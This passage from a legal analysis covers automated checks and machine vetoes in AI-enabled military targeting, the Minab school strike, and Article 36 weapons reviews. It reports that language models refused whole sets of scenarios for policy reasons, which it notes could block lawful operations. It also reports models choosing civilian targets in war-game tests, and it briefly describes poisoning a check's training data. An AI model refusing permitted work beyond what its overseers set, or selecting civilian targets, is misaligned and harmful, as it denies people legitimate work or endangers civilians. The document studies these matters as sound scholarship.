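Attackers most often explain a missing precaution by saying that they had no time for it. Sometimes the enemy causes the time pressure, as when a crew has four minutes before a launcher fires, but sometimes the attackers cause it themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it then uses as an excuse. If a force adopts an AI-enabled way of fighting that leaves less time for verification, the lack of time cannot excuse a failure to take feasible precautions.

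Armies are deliberately speeding up their targeting. British forces tried out Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes.

Human Rights Watch is an advocacy organisation proposing how states should read the law, but Wolf's stages give its argument a firmer basis, because the choice of method is one of the stages that the duty covers. Suppose an army has enough analysts to verify 50 targets a day properly, and then adopts software that proposes 500. Each analyst now has a tenth of the time per target. An analyst with one minute left may be unable to do more, but the army's earlier decision to produce 500 targets with the same staff was also subject to the duty of precaution. A lawyer can therefore accept that the analyst had no time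 and still ask whether the commander could have set a slower pace.

Wolf's weighing is less strict than Human Rights Watch's rule seems to be. It lets the army argue that the extra strikes were worth the poorer verification, for example because they destroyed launchers before the enemy could use them. Speed can also be useful in itself at the start of a war, before a surprised enemy has moved its aircraft or dispersed its troops. Every attacker chooses its tempo to some extent, and a rule that ignored all the military benefits of speed would go further than Article 57 does. But if the army says it had no time for better verification, it has to justify its pace by what that pace achieved.

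Lack of time is an especially weak excuse for failing to run an automated check, since comparing a set of coordinates with a list takes seconds. Time matters more for the human review that a hold requires. To save time, a force could let holds expire on targets that are about to move or fire, while keeping them on buildings.

### When the check stops working

An enemy that knows an attacker relies on satellites and data links will try to disable them. Blank considers how the law applies when forces have to fight "in the dark", with their technology jammed, deceived or destroyed. The duty does not change. A force that has lost the drones it usually uses to verify targets must still do everything feasible to verify them with the means it has left. Feasible precautions may then mean using an observer on the ground or an older photograph, delaying the attack, or choosing a different target.

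Losing an automated check does not permit an attacker to strike as if the check had found nothing wrong, but it does not automatically forbid the strike either. A soldier who can see enemy artillery firing from an empty field does not need software to confirm the target. If the software was the only way to tell a barracks from a school, and nothing can replace it, the attacker has failed to verify the target and should hold back.

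Engineers have to decide in advance what a machine veto does when it loses its data. If it lets strikes proceed, enemy jamming removes the protection and puts civilians at risk. If it blocks all strikes, the enemy can halt an offensive by jamming one signal. The feasibility test supports different defaults for different targets, such as blocking strikes in a city and allowing them in open desert.

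A lost link also affects the override. A missile that detects a possible hospital and waits for an officer's decision needs a connection to the officer. If the enemy jams that connection, nobody can release the missile, and the hold becomes a final veto even when the detection is wrong. An advisory alert becomes useless because it reaches no one. Designers cannot promise human control in flight if the enemy can cut it off, so the people who approve the launch need to know whether the missile will hold or continue its attack when it loses the link.

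Partial failure may be more dangerous than complete failure, because staff may not notice it. If an enemy feeds a satellite receiver a false position, a program can check the wrong location against an accurate list of hospitals. Bad weather can also make recognition software less reliable. Military Times cites 2024 data in which the Maven targeting system's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather. Newer versions may do much better, but a commander would still need to know in which conditions to distrust the result.

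Forces can prepare for this. The US Navy is looking for ways to navigate without GPS, and the Army's artillery school has returned to teaching maps and the mathematics of gunnery. Blank wants the same preparation for legal judgment. Blank quotes a military lawyer who thinks detailed procedures for estimating civilian harm have replaced proportionality analysis for so long that many commanders can no longer do it themselves. A force that adopts an automated check could similarly lose the skill of verifying targets without it. When jamming is likely, training people to work without the check is itself a feasible precaution.

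### The strike on the school in Minab

These questions arose in practice when the United States struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran* counts 156 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to withhold its report until after the midterm elections. Much of what the public knows therefore comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

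These sources agree most about the data. American forces were attacking a neighbouring Iranian base that had once included the school building. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, writes that the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that the school was on the target list and that its play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, concludes in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, not a casualty of the attack on the base.

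In Wolf's terms, this was probably a mistake in classification. The attackers thought they were hitting a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which can qualify as a military objective, but they wrongly counted a school as part of it. Software that only confirmed the missile was approaching the building in the target file would not have helped.

The reports most important for automated checks concern warnings the military already had. In July three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's findings, adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on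 School Massacre* (2026), two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly at the start of the war. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

The evidence on AI's role is less clear. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets in the campaign and help select munitions. These reports do not show that Maven chose the school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who attributed the strike to human error, and officials told reporters that an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely.

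In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) relayed the report in a newsletter under an overstated headline that the Pentagon blamed AI. Bloomberg's account and the earlier one may both be right, because people can rely too much on software that ranks or processes targets even if a human or an old database first put the target on the list.

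Organisations that have publicly assessed the legality of the Minab school strike have been highly critical. Human Rights Watch said that the findings could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake", and Amnesty also found a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine the available evidence on whether the strike violated IHL in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, and discuss American accountability in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that the law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after such attacks. Feasibility, for example, is hard to judge quickly because it depends on what planners knew and what else they had to do that week.

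An emblem detector would have missed the error, since the school displayed no red cross. A comparison with a source independent of the old records would have had a better chance of catching it. According to the Los Angeles Times, whose report The Decoder summarises, some targeting experts hope for software that compares targets with services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for human review. If the play area was visible in 2017, such a program could have identified the school, provided that it recognised playgrounds or that the map labelled the building. It would also have flagged bases with sports fields or family housing, so people would have had to check the images.

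On the available reports, a check of this kind passes the feasibility test fairly easily. The images were public, the building could not move, and an analyst might have needed only minutes to see that something was wrong. But the deaths in Minab should be weighed against the effort of reviewing all the old files, not just the one with the mistake, because nobody knew before the strike which one that was.

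Suppose 1,000 files were too old and each needed half an hour of an analyst's time. Fifty analysts would finish in ten hours. Five would need 100 hours, which might well have delayed the opening attack. The number of analysts was partly the Pentagon's choice, as was the date of the attack. If staffing cuts contributed, as Bloomberg's sources say, the same objection applies to the shortage of analysts as to the shortage of time. The United States could answer that it needed surprise, but that would justify speed only for targets that surprise helped it to hit. It could have waited a day to strike a building that had stood in the same place for years.

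CNN's account also bears on whether a check should be able to stop a strike. If it is right, the military had something close to an advisory alert, which correctly flagged the data as old, and commanders went ahead anyway. A hold would have kept the school off the strike list until someone reviewed it again. A final veto would also have saved the school, but it would have blocked every lawful target whose file was old, even though a short review could have cleared them. The case for a hold still depends on how the override works. The commanders who bypassed the alerts to save time could have released a thousand held targets with a single order, unless the system made them confirm each one separately after reviewing the evidence again.

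## What would prove that a check reduces civilian harm

The comparison between a hold for review and a final veto used invented error rates, but a lawyer arguing that the law requires a real check or veto needs evidence of what it achieves. Researchers know a good deal about why strikes go wrong and something about how language models reason about targets. But no published study appears to have measured whether adopting an automated check reduced civilian deaths.

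### Why strikes go wrong

The most detailed evidence on causes comes from CNA, the American non-profit that runs the Center for Naval Analyses. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) draw on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere. They find that the two main causes are misidentification, in which a force attacks civilians it believes are a military target, and collateral damage, in which it attacks a real target and harms civilians nearby. In about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, American and allied forces had misidentified the target. They had assumed that their problem was collateral damage, and the measures they took between 2006 and 2008 did not work.

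Soldiers can misidentify someone by misreading their appearance or behaviour, or by attaching correct information to the wrong person, as when a drone crew loses sight of a fighter's car and follows a family's instead. Planners have sometimes foreseen and accepted collateral damage, but in most of the incidents they had not. Civilians were inside a building where no one had seen them, walked into the area at the last moment, or died in an explosion that the weapon set off. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 summary, counts 12 such pathways to civilian harm and says that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them.

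Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four functions to start with. The false alarms in the table are illustrations added here.

| Function | Mistake it addresses | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for people entering the target area | An operator zooms in on the target and misses a passer-by | The newcomer is another fighter |
| Compare new images with those used to estimate civilian harm | Civilians have moved in since the estimate | Soldiers have parked more vehicles outside |
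| Notice that a crew is now tracking a different vehicle | The crew has swapped a fighter's car for a family's | The same car looks different in shadow |
| Recognise protective emblems | The crew overlooks a red cross | The enemy has painted the cross on an arms store |

The study identifies opportunities but does not measure results. Lewis and Ilachinski drew up a grid of 26 ways to protect civilians and 33 kinds of AI, and used their own judgment to mark the promising combinations. They call their report "merely a first step". Three of the four functions would alert people, and the other would help them notice a change. Lewis and Ilachinski also think software could pause an attack when certain risk factors are present, which would be a machine veto. They do not ask whether a pause would work better than an alert.

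They do report results for measures that did not use AI. After CNA analysed incidents in Afghanistan in 2009, commanders tightened the rules on air strikes and changed procedures at checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and then kept falling. In another reform, forces stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians, but this removed one of the only ways to warn drivers, and civilian harm rose overall. The ban addressed a real cause of harm, so identifying a cause is not enough to show that a remedy will reduce civilian harm overall.

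A single incident can also support opposite conclusions. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker who had been loading water jugs into a car. Lewis and Ilachinski think several of their proposed functions might have helped avert the strike. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) raises the possibility that software trained to spot car bombs had first picked out the car, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know.

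### Project Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published a comparison of American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates Maven's introduction at an airbase there to December 2017. The figures below cover two years on each side of that date and come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the version in The Intercept. The last row is calculated from the others.

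| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but a difference of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

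Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the danger to civilians even without any software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of AI from those of the other changes.

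Shabibi's main conclusion, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is well supported. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but suggests that AI caused the rise, which the data cannot establish.

The finding bears only indirectly on vetoes because Maven found targets and did not block strikes. Airwars reports that, after American strikes in Iraq, an official at US Central Command said the military used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home, two of whom died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. An automated check would have run after Maven's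 detection and searched for reasons not to attack.

Even so, the Somali figures are evidence against the general claim that AI in targeting protects civilians. They also suggest that an increase in strikes could outweigh the benefit of a check. If software that finds targets triples the number of strikes, and a check halves the risk of a mistake in each one, the number of mistaken strikes still rises by half. A check that relies on the same image recognition as the targeting software may also share its faults. Shabibi cites a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent.

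### What tests of AI have measured

A language model might handle checks that require some legal judgment, such as whether a plan takes account of a clinic next door, but researchers have mostly tested models as planners. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 30 simulated air wars each. In each simulation, one model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions. These included strikes on military bases, targets with both civilian and military uses such as railway stations, and purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

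All three models chose civilian targets: Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 percent. These rates are rough because each model ran only 30 simulations, and Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 percent. The models also accepted more harm as the wars went on, with the average expected toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rising from 16.5 casualties in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would check someone else's plan, since a model that chooses civilian targets in a war game might still object when an officer asks whether a proposed target is lawful.

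*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, comes closer to measuring that. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave a lawful recommendation 92.0 percent of the time, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 31.0 percent of the time. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent.

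The more relevant score for a check is how often a model named the legal constraints that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 named 90.4 percent of them from a written scenario, but a check on a real strike would first have to extract the facts from images and intelligence reports. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, so current models may well do better.

Small models matter because a missile cannot depend on a distant data centre. Li and colleagues ran three of them on a laptop, where they typically took about 30 seconds to answer, though the test allowed only five. Compressing the models made them faster but much worse, with Llama-3.2-3B's rate of lawful recommendations falling from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. On these results, a headquarters could use a language model to review tomorrow's targets, but a missile could not use one to respond to a red cross it detects two seconds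 before impact.

Military law experts wrote the scoring checklists, but the three language models that applied them were also among the nine under test. The checklists limit how far the models' scores can favour their own answers but may not remove the bias.

None of these experiments measures how often a check wrongly blocks a lawful action. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violations of the laws of war. Most refused more than 90 percent, and the best refused more than 98 percent. But the test included no lawful requests, so a program that refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

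In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro declined to answer 18.4 percent of the scenarios. All three closed commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, which Li and colleagues attribute to company policy on sensitive topics. A veto built on such a model could block an entire campaign for reasons unrelated to the law.

A check should also give the same answer whichever side is attacking. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests this by swapping the names of the parties. In one scenario, a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a single suspected militant kills 106 civilians. The response called the attack a severe violation whether Saudi Arabia or Yemen dropped the bomb, but it first questioned the scenario's premise when the attacker was Yemen.

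There is less public evidence on the simpler job of recognising emblems. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard object-detection program finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Lewis and Ilachinski mention that Australian forces have tried emblem recognition in the field. These demonstrations show that software can find a clearly visible emblem, but they give no error rate for emblems that are dirty, half hidden or seen at an angle.

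CNA points out that crews who rely on infrared sensors are less likely to see coloured emblems, and software that receives only the same infrared image will have the same problem. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, warns that if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets, their systems will not give priority to civilians and protected objects. Just Security's article suggests that this has already happened, because protective emblems seem to be missing from the data used to train military models, or to be treated only as background noise.

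### How well people do without a check

A check can make mistakes and still be worth using if people make more mistakes without it. Human error is well documented. The New York Times obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State. They describe flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In Ramadi in 2015, for example, American forces saw a man drag a child into a building, mistook the child for an "unknown heavy object" and struck the building. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines other American errors, including the 2015 bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients.

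But researchers cannot calculate an error rate from these records, because they contain failures and leave out successes. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to get a better view, saw two children, and held fire. Cases like this do not appear in casualty reports, so researchers have no human score to compare with Claude's 92 percent.

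The important comparison is between officers with the check and officers without it, since officers may become less careful when they expect software to catch their mistakes. Suppose officers working alone make 10 mistaken strikes in every 1,000, and relying on a check raises this to 15 before the check intervenes. A veto that stops 80 percent of those mistakes would leave 3, but one that stops 30 percent would leave an average of 10.5, making civilians slightly worse off than with no check.

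### How many tests are enough

If a check passes about 60 tests without a miss, its developers can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of the dangers it should catch. A check that missed 5 percent would have a 0.95^59 chance, just under 5 percent, of passing 59 tests in a row. To show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the developers need about 300 tests without a miss. If the check misses once, they need 93 tests in total to show a rate below 5 percent and 473 to show a rate below 1 percent.

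The tests must be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one hospital amount to little more than a single test. The tests must also resemble the conditions of use, because a check that works on clear summer days may fail in smoke or snow. A force that wanted to show a miss rate below 1 percent in each of six kinds of terrain and weather would need about 1,800 tests, or about 300 for each.

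Developers have to test a check on staged scenes, simulations or records of past errors, because they can't wait for enough mistakes to occur in a war. If one planned strike in 100 is a mistake, a force would have to plan about 30,000 strikes, more than twice as many as the United States carried out in Iran, to come across 300 mistakes. Developers also need a separate set of lawful targets to measure how often the check wrongly blocks a strike.

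Even a check with known error rates might not save lives, for instance if officers ignored it. The direct test is to compare strikes made with the check and strikes made without it. For an expected fall in the share of mistaken strikes from *p₁* to *p₂*, a standard formula gives the number of strikes required in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

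The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If a check halves the rate of mistaken strikes from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, each group needs about 4,700 strikes. On average, the group without the check would then contain 47 mistaken strikes, and the group with it 23 or 24.

Researchers need fewer strikes to detect a change in civilian harm where such harm is more common. If one strike in seven harmed civilians, as in Somalia before Maven, about 300 strikes in each group would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. Airwars compared groups of 64 and 153 strikes, so it could easily have missed a large fall or rise in civilian harm.

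A fair comparison would assign the check to strikes at random, because otherwise a force might use it mainly in the most dangerous places. Few commanders would agree to switch off a working safeguard at random. But if a force had too little equipment for every unit, it could issue what it had in random order and compare the units that had received it with those still waiting.

The force could also run the software on old strike files that include both mistaken and lawful strikes. This would measure how often the software misses dangers or wrongly blocks strikes, but not how officers respond to it. To study their responses, the force could run an exercise in which some officers receive alerts and others face a veto on the same cases. This would directly test whether a veto prevents more harm than a warning. It would also be much faster than a field trial, because each officer could work through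 dozens of cases in a day.

Field data need careful interpretation. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend tracking the share of strikes that harm civilians, but note that it also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians. Recorded harm also depends on how thoroughly a force investigates casualties. If a force adopted a check and began investigating more thoroughly at the same time, its recorded harm could rise even if actual harm fell.

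### Enemies who try to fool the check

Sample-size calculations hold only if future cases resemble the tests, but an enemy can look for the one condition in which a check fails and create it repeatedly. A program that passes 300 random tests may fail every time somebody covers an emblem with a certain pattern of tape. Galliott and Scholz reply to the example of the doctored stop signs that another recognition system read them correctly, but this shows only that one trick failed against one system. Testers would also need people who try to defeat the check and can change tactics when it improves.

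An enemy might want a check to overlook a real hospital, because an attack on it would cause an outcry. Just Security's article mentions the risk that someone could make a check do this by poisoning its training data, which means planting misleading examples in it. Usually, though, an enemy gains more by making its own military sites look protected.

Even perfect recognition of protective emblems is not enough when the enemy misuses them. Suppose planners are about to strike 10 hospitals whose emblems they have overlooked and 40 arms stores that the enemy has marked with red crosses. A flawless emblem detector would flag all 50, though 40 are lawful targets. Planners can tell Galliott and Scholz's missile to expect a false emblem only if they have discovered the deception. A temporary hold would give staff a chance to tell the arms stores from the hospitals. A final veto would protect all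 40 arms stores, and the enemy would soon paint more crosses. Lewis and Ilachinski make the same caveat about misused symbols, and their emblem detector alerts the operator or the chain of command.

Machine-readable emblems might help. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) distinguishes between recognising a visible sign and detecting a signal that the protected site sends out. A radio beacon on a hospital could work at night and through smoke, and it would no longer matter that an infrared camera can't see red paint. But an enemy could jam the beacon or put a copy on a rocket launcher, and a hospital might hesitate to broadcast its position to an attacker who wanted to hit it. Encryption could prove who had issued a beacon, but not what was inside the building. The ICRC has explored new kinds of emblem, though according to Just Security's article, the technical demands of existing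 proposals hinder wide adoption.

Another approach is to improve the list of protected places. CNA's 2023 summary describes a system, then in development under the American aid agency USAID, that would let hospitals and aid groups report their locations directly to armed forces. It would record who registered each site and when on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. An entry could still be false, and CNA expects militaries to verify the reports by other means where appropriate.

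### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic safeguard can cause a disaster, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Software on the aircraft was meant to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor wrongly reported such an angle. The software pushed the nose down, then did so again after the pilots corrected it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

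The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual before the first crash and assumed that crews would quickly recognise the fault and correct it. The revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and never pushes the nose down so hard that pilots cannot counter it by pulling back on the controls. Designers of a machine veto could similarly require two independent sources before it blocks a strike, and test it with officers who are tired, busy and unsure why it has acted.

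The comparison is limited because pushing down an airliner's nose is dangerous in itself, whereas blocking a strike before launch usually leaves things as they were. A veto that diverts a missile in flight is more like Boeing's software, because it sends a weapon somewhere new based on a sensor reading. The harm from a bad veto may also be harder to see. Two crashes within five months led regulators to ground the fleet. But if a veto wrongly protects a rocket launcher that kills people the next day, investigators may blame only the enemy, and the software fault could persist for years.

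### How much proof the law requires

Article 57 does not mention proof, and commanders' duty to use tools such as binoculars has never depended on a controlled trial. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles 2025) cites the argument that the duty of constant care includes efforts to use new technology, such as AI, to give planners more information. A duty to make such efforts can apply before anyone knows how well the technology works.

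A reasonable expectation of benefit should therefore be enough when little would be lost if it proved wrong. Suppose planners think there is a 30 percent chance that comparing targets with a new list of hospitals would prevent 5 of the 10 mistaken strikes in every 1,000, and a 70 percent chance that it would do nothing. The expected benefit is 1.5 fewer mistaken strikes per 1,000. That benefit is not statistically proven, but if the comparison takes seconds and only produces alerts, a reasonable commander would run it.

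Armed forces hold most of the relevant data, including the files of strikes that went wrong. If the duty to use a check began only once somebody had proved that it reduces civilian harm, a force could avoid the duty by never testing the check. Governments and companies also often express confidence in the benefits of these systems when promoting them. A Palantir spokesperson, for example, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. A government that bought a system on that basis would find it awkward to cite a lack of evidence when asked why it had left the protective functions switched off.

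The danger is that a vendor's promises could be enough to make any plausible program compulsory. The expectation that a program will reduce civilian harm must therefore rest on tests in conditions like those the force will face, and the force must reconsider the program when its own results are bad. Ending warning shots in Afghanistan, for example, was a reasonable precaution until the data showed that the change was causing deaths.

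A final veto needs stronger evidence because it can cause deaths as well as prevent them. At a minimum, its supporters should be able to give its rate of false blocks and show that officers with a veto make fewer harmful mistakes than officers with an alert. Nobody has published those figures for a military system, so a final veto that relies on a language model's legal judgment cannot yet meet this standard. Checking targets against current maps and hospital lists can already meet the lower standard, at least when the check is used as an alert or a short hold.

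## Legal review of a machine veto before use

States could use an existing legal procedure to gather evidence about a machine veto. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. This review is meant to keep unlawful weapons out of service. For a veto, the record of the review may matter more, because a state that has tested and approved a veto will find it harder to explain why its forces did not use it.

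### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review a weapon applies in peacetime. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a state must start its review as soon as it studies a weapon. This first review can be brief, but the state must usually examine the weapon more closely once development begins. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's approval. Reviewers judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, so they need not foresee every misuse. They must consider all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. They can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it on conditions, such as not firing a mortar at targets in residential areas.

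Article 36 leaves the method of review to each state, which may use a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. According to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), some states proposed an international mechanism for assessing new weapons during the drafting of the Protocol, but this did not win wide support. Buchan accepts that even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser, but doubts that the two would always understand a complex AI system well enough. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they are.

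More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, yet Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2017) warned that the small number of formal procedures could weaken Article 36 as a control on military technology. A SIPRI compendium describes how nine countries conduct reviews: Belgium, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Fourteen states took part in a forum on reviews in 2015, according to the UK government (2016). Some states may review weapons without saying so, but many parties probably do not meet their obligation.

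The United States is not a party to the Protocol and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, but it began reviewing weapons before the Protocol existed and still does so as a matter of policy. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe the procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A Defense Department directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. The lawyers ask whether its design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They may then recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement. Israel, which is not a party either, also reviews weapons.

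A non-party may still have a narrower legal duty to review weapons. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Israel have joined, requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan argues that a state cannot do this without checking a weapon before fielding it. But this duty would not require the state to review a weapon during early research or to check it against law other than IHL.

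### Whether Article 36 covers a veto

A machine veto injures no one, so it does not obviously count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Whether it counts depends on where a force installs it.

The case for a review is strongest when the check is inside a munition. Galliott and Scholz, whose missile turns away from unexpected protective emblems, accept that putting their device in a weapon would require an Article 36 review, because states must review a weapon again when they alter its function. A Belgian officer explained in a post published by the ICRC that Belgium applies this rule even to an added accessory. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that reviewers of a missile must consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it. According to an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, AI enhancements to munitions such as Israel's Spike LR II missile also fall under Article 36.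 An emblem detector that can change where a missile lands is hard to dismiss as a minor alteration.

A check can also be part of the fire-control chain, the equipment that takes a weapon from aiming to firing. On a ship, for example, software might have to clear a target before the launcher will release a missile. Buchan treats a component as part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon, and cites Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system because it runs without interruption from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. Software that can lock the launcher seems integral in the same way.

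If a person acts between the check and the launcher, the software may instead be a "means of warfare". Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, defined "means" as equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute, notes (2022) that this definition includes mine-clearance vehicles, which are not designed to hurt anyone. A veto also directly affects offensive capability, though by preventing fire.

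Headquarters software that only advises is the hardest case. Buchan would review decision-support systems that process information for targeting, such as Israel's Lavender, even when people make the final decision, but not software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. Klonowska proposes four criteria: whether the item could lead to breaches of international law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it interprets or filters information rather than just displaying it, and whether the military intends to use it in hostilities.

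An advisory alert could meet all four criteria. It filters information about targets, and it could contribute to an unlawful attack if staff took the absence of an alert as proof that a building was not a hospital. But in the yearbook chapter *Article 36* (2022), Klonowska words the criteria differently and requires an item to contribute to "critical offensive capabilities". A program that only checks for reasons not to attack fits that wording poorly. Its supporters could reply that a force that trusts its checks will attack in places it would otherwise avoid, so the checks add to its offensive capability.

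Goussac and Liivoja would avoid this argument by having lawyers review any software that performs a function international law regulates. Article 57 regulates target verification, so a program that helps with it would qualify for review whatever it is called. This approach is more sensible for a safeguard, because a definition based on offensive capability could exempt software that commanders rely on to keep their attacks lawful. But it is a recommendation, and states have not settled the point. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that what counts as a means, apart from weapons, was "up for debate".

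Parties to the Protocol must review both weapons and other means of warfare, so it makes little difference to them whether a check is part of a weapon or a separate means of warfare. The distinction matters more in the United States, which, according to Buchan, reviews only weapons and weapon systems. An emblem detector in an American missile would need a review, but an advisory program at a headquarters might not. Lawyers might still examine the program when the Defense Department buys it, because another of the department's directives requires information systems as well as weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict.

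### What reviewers would examine

A veto would easily pass the three American questions because it does not cause suffering, cannot be aimed at anyone and does not belong to a banned category. The harder legal questions come from targeting law. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that reviewers should apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions when a system itself makes the assessments those rules require. A veto that estimates whether civilian harm would be excessive clearly makes such an assessment, and an emblem detector does a smaller part of the same work.

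Reviewers would begin with the intended use. An emblem detector may be harmless if it supplements human verification, but dangerous if it replaces the analysts who used to study the target. The approval should therefore state which dangers the veto is designed to detect and which human checks must continue. It should also warn commanders that the absence of a block doesn't mean anyone has verified the target.

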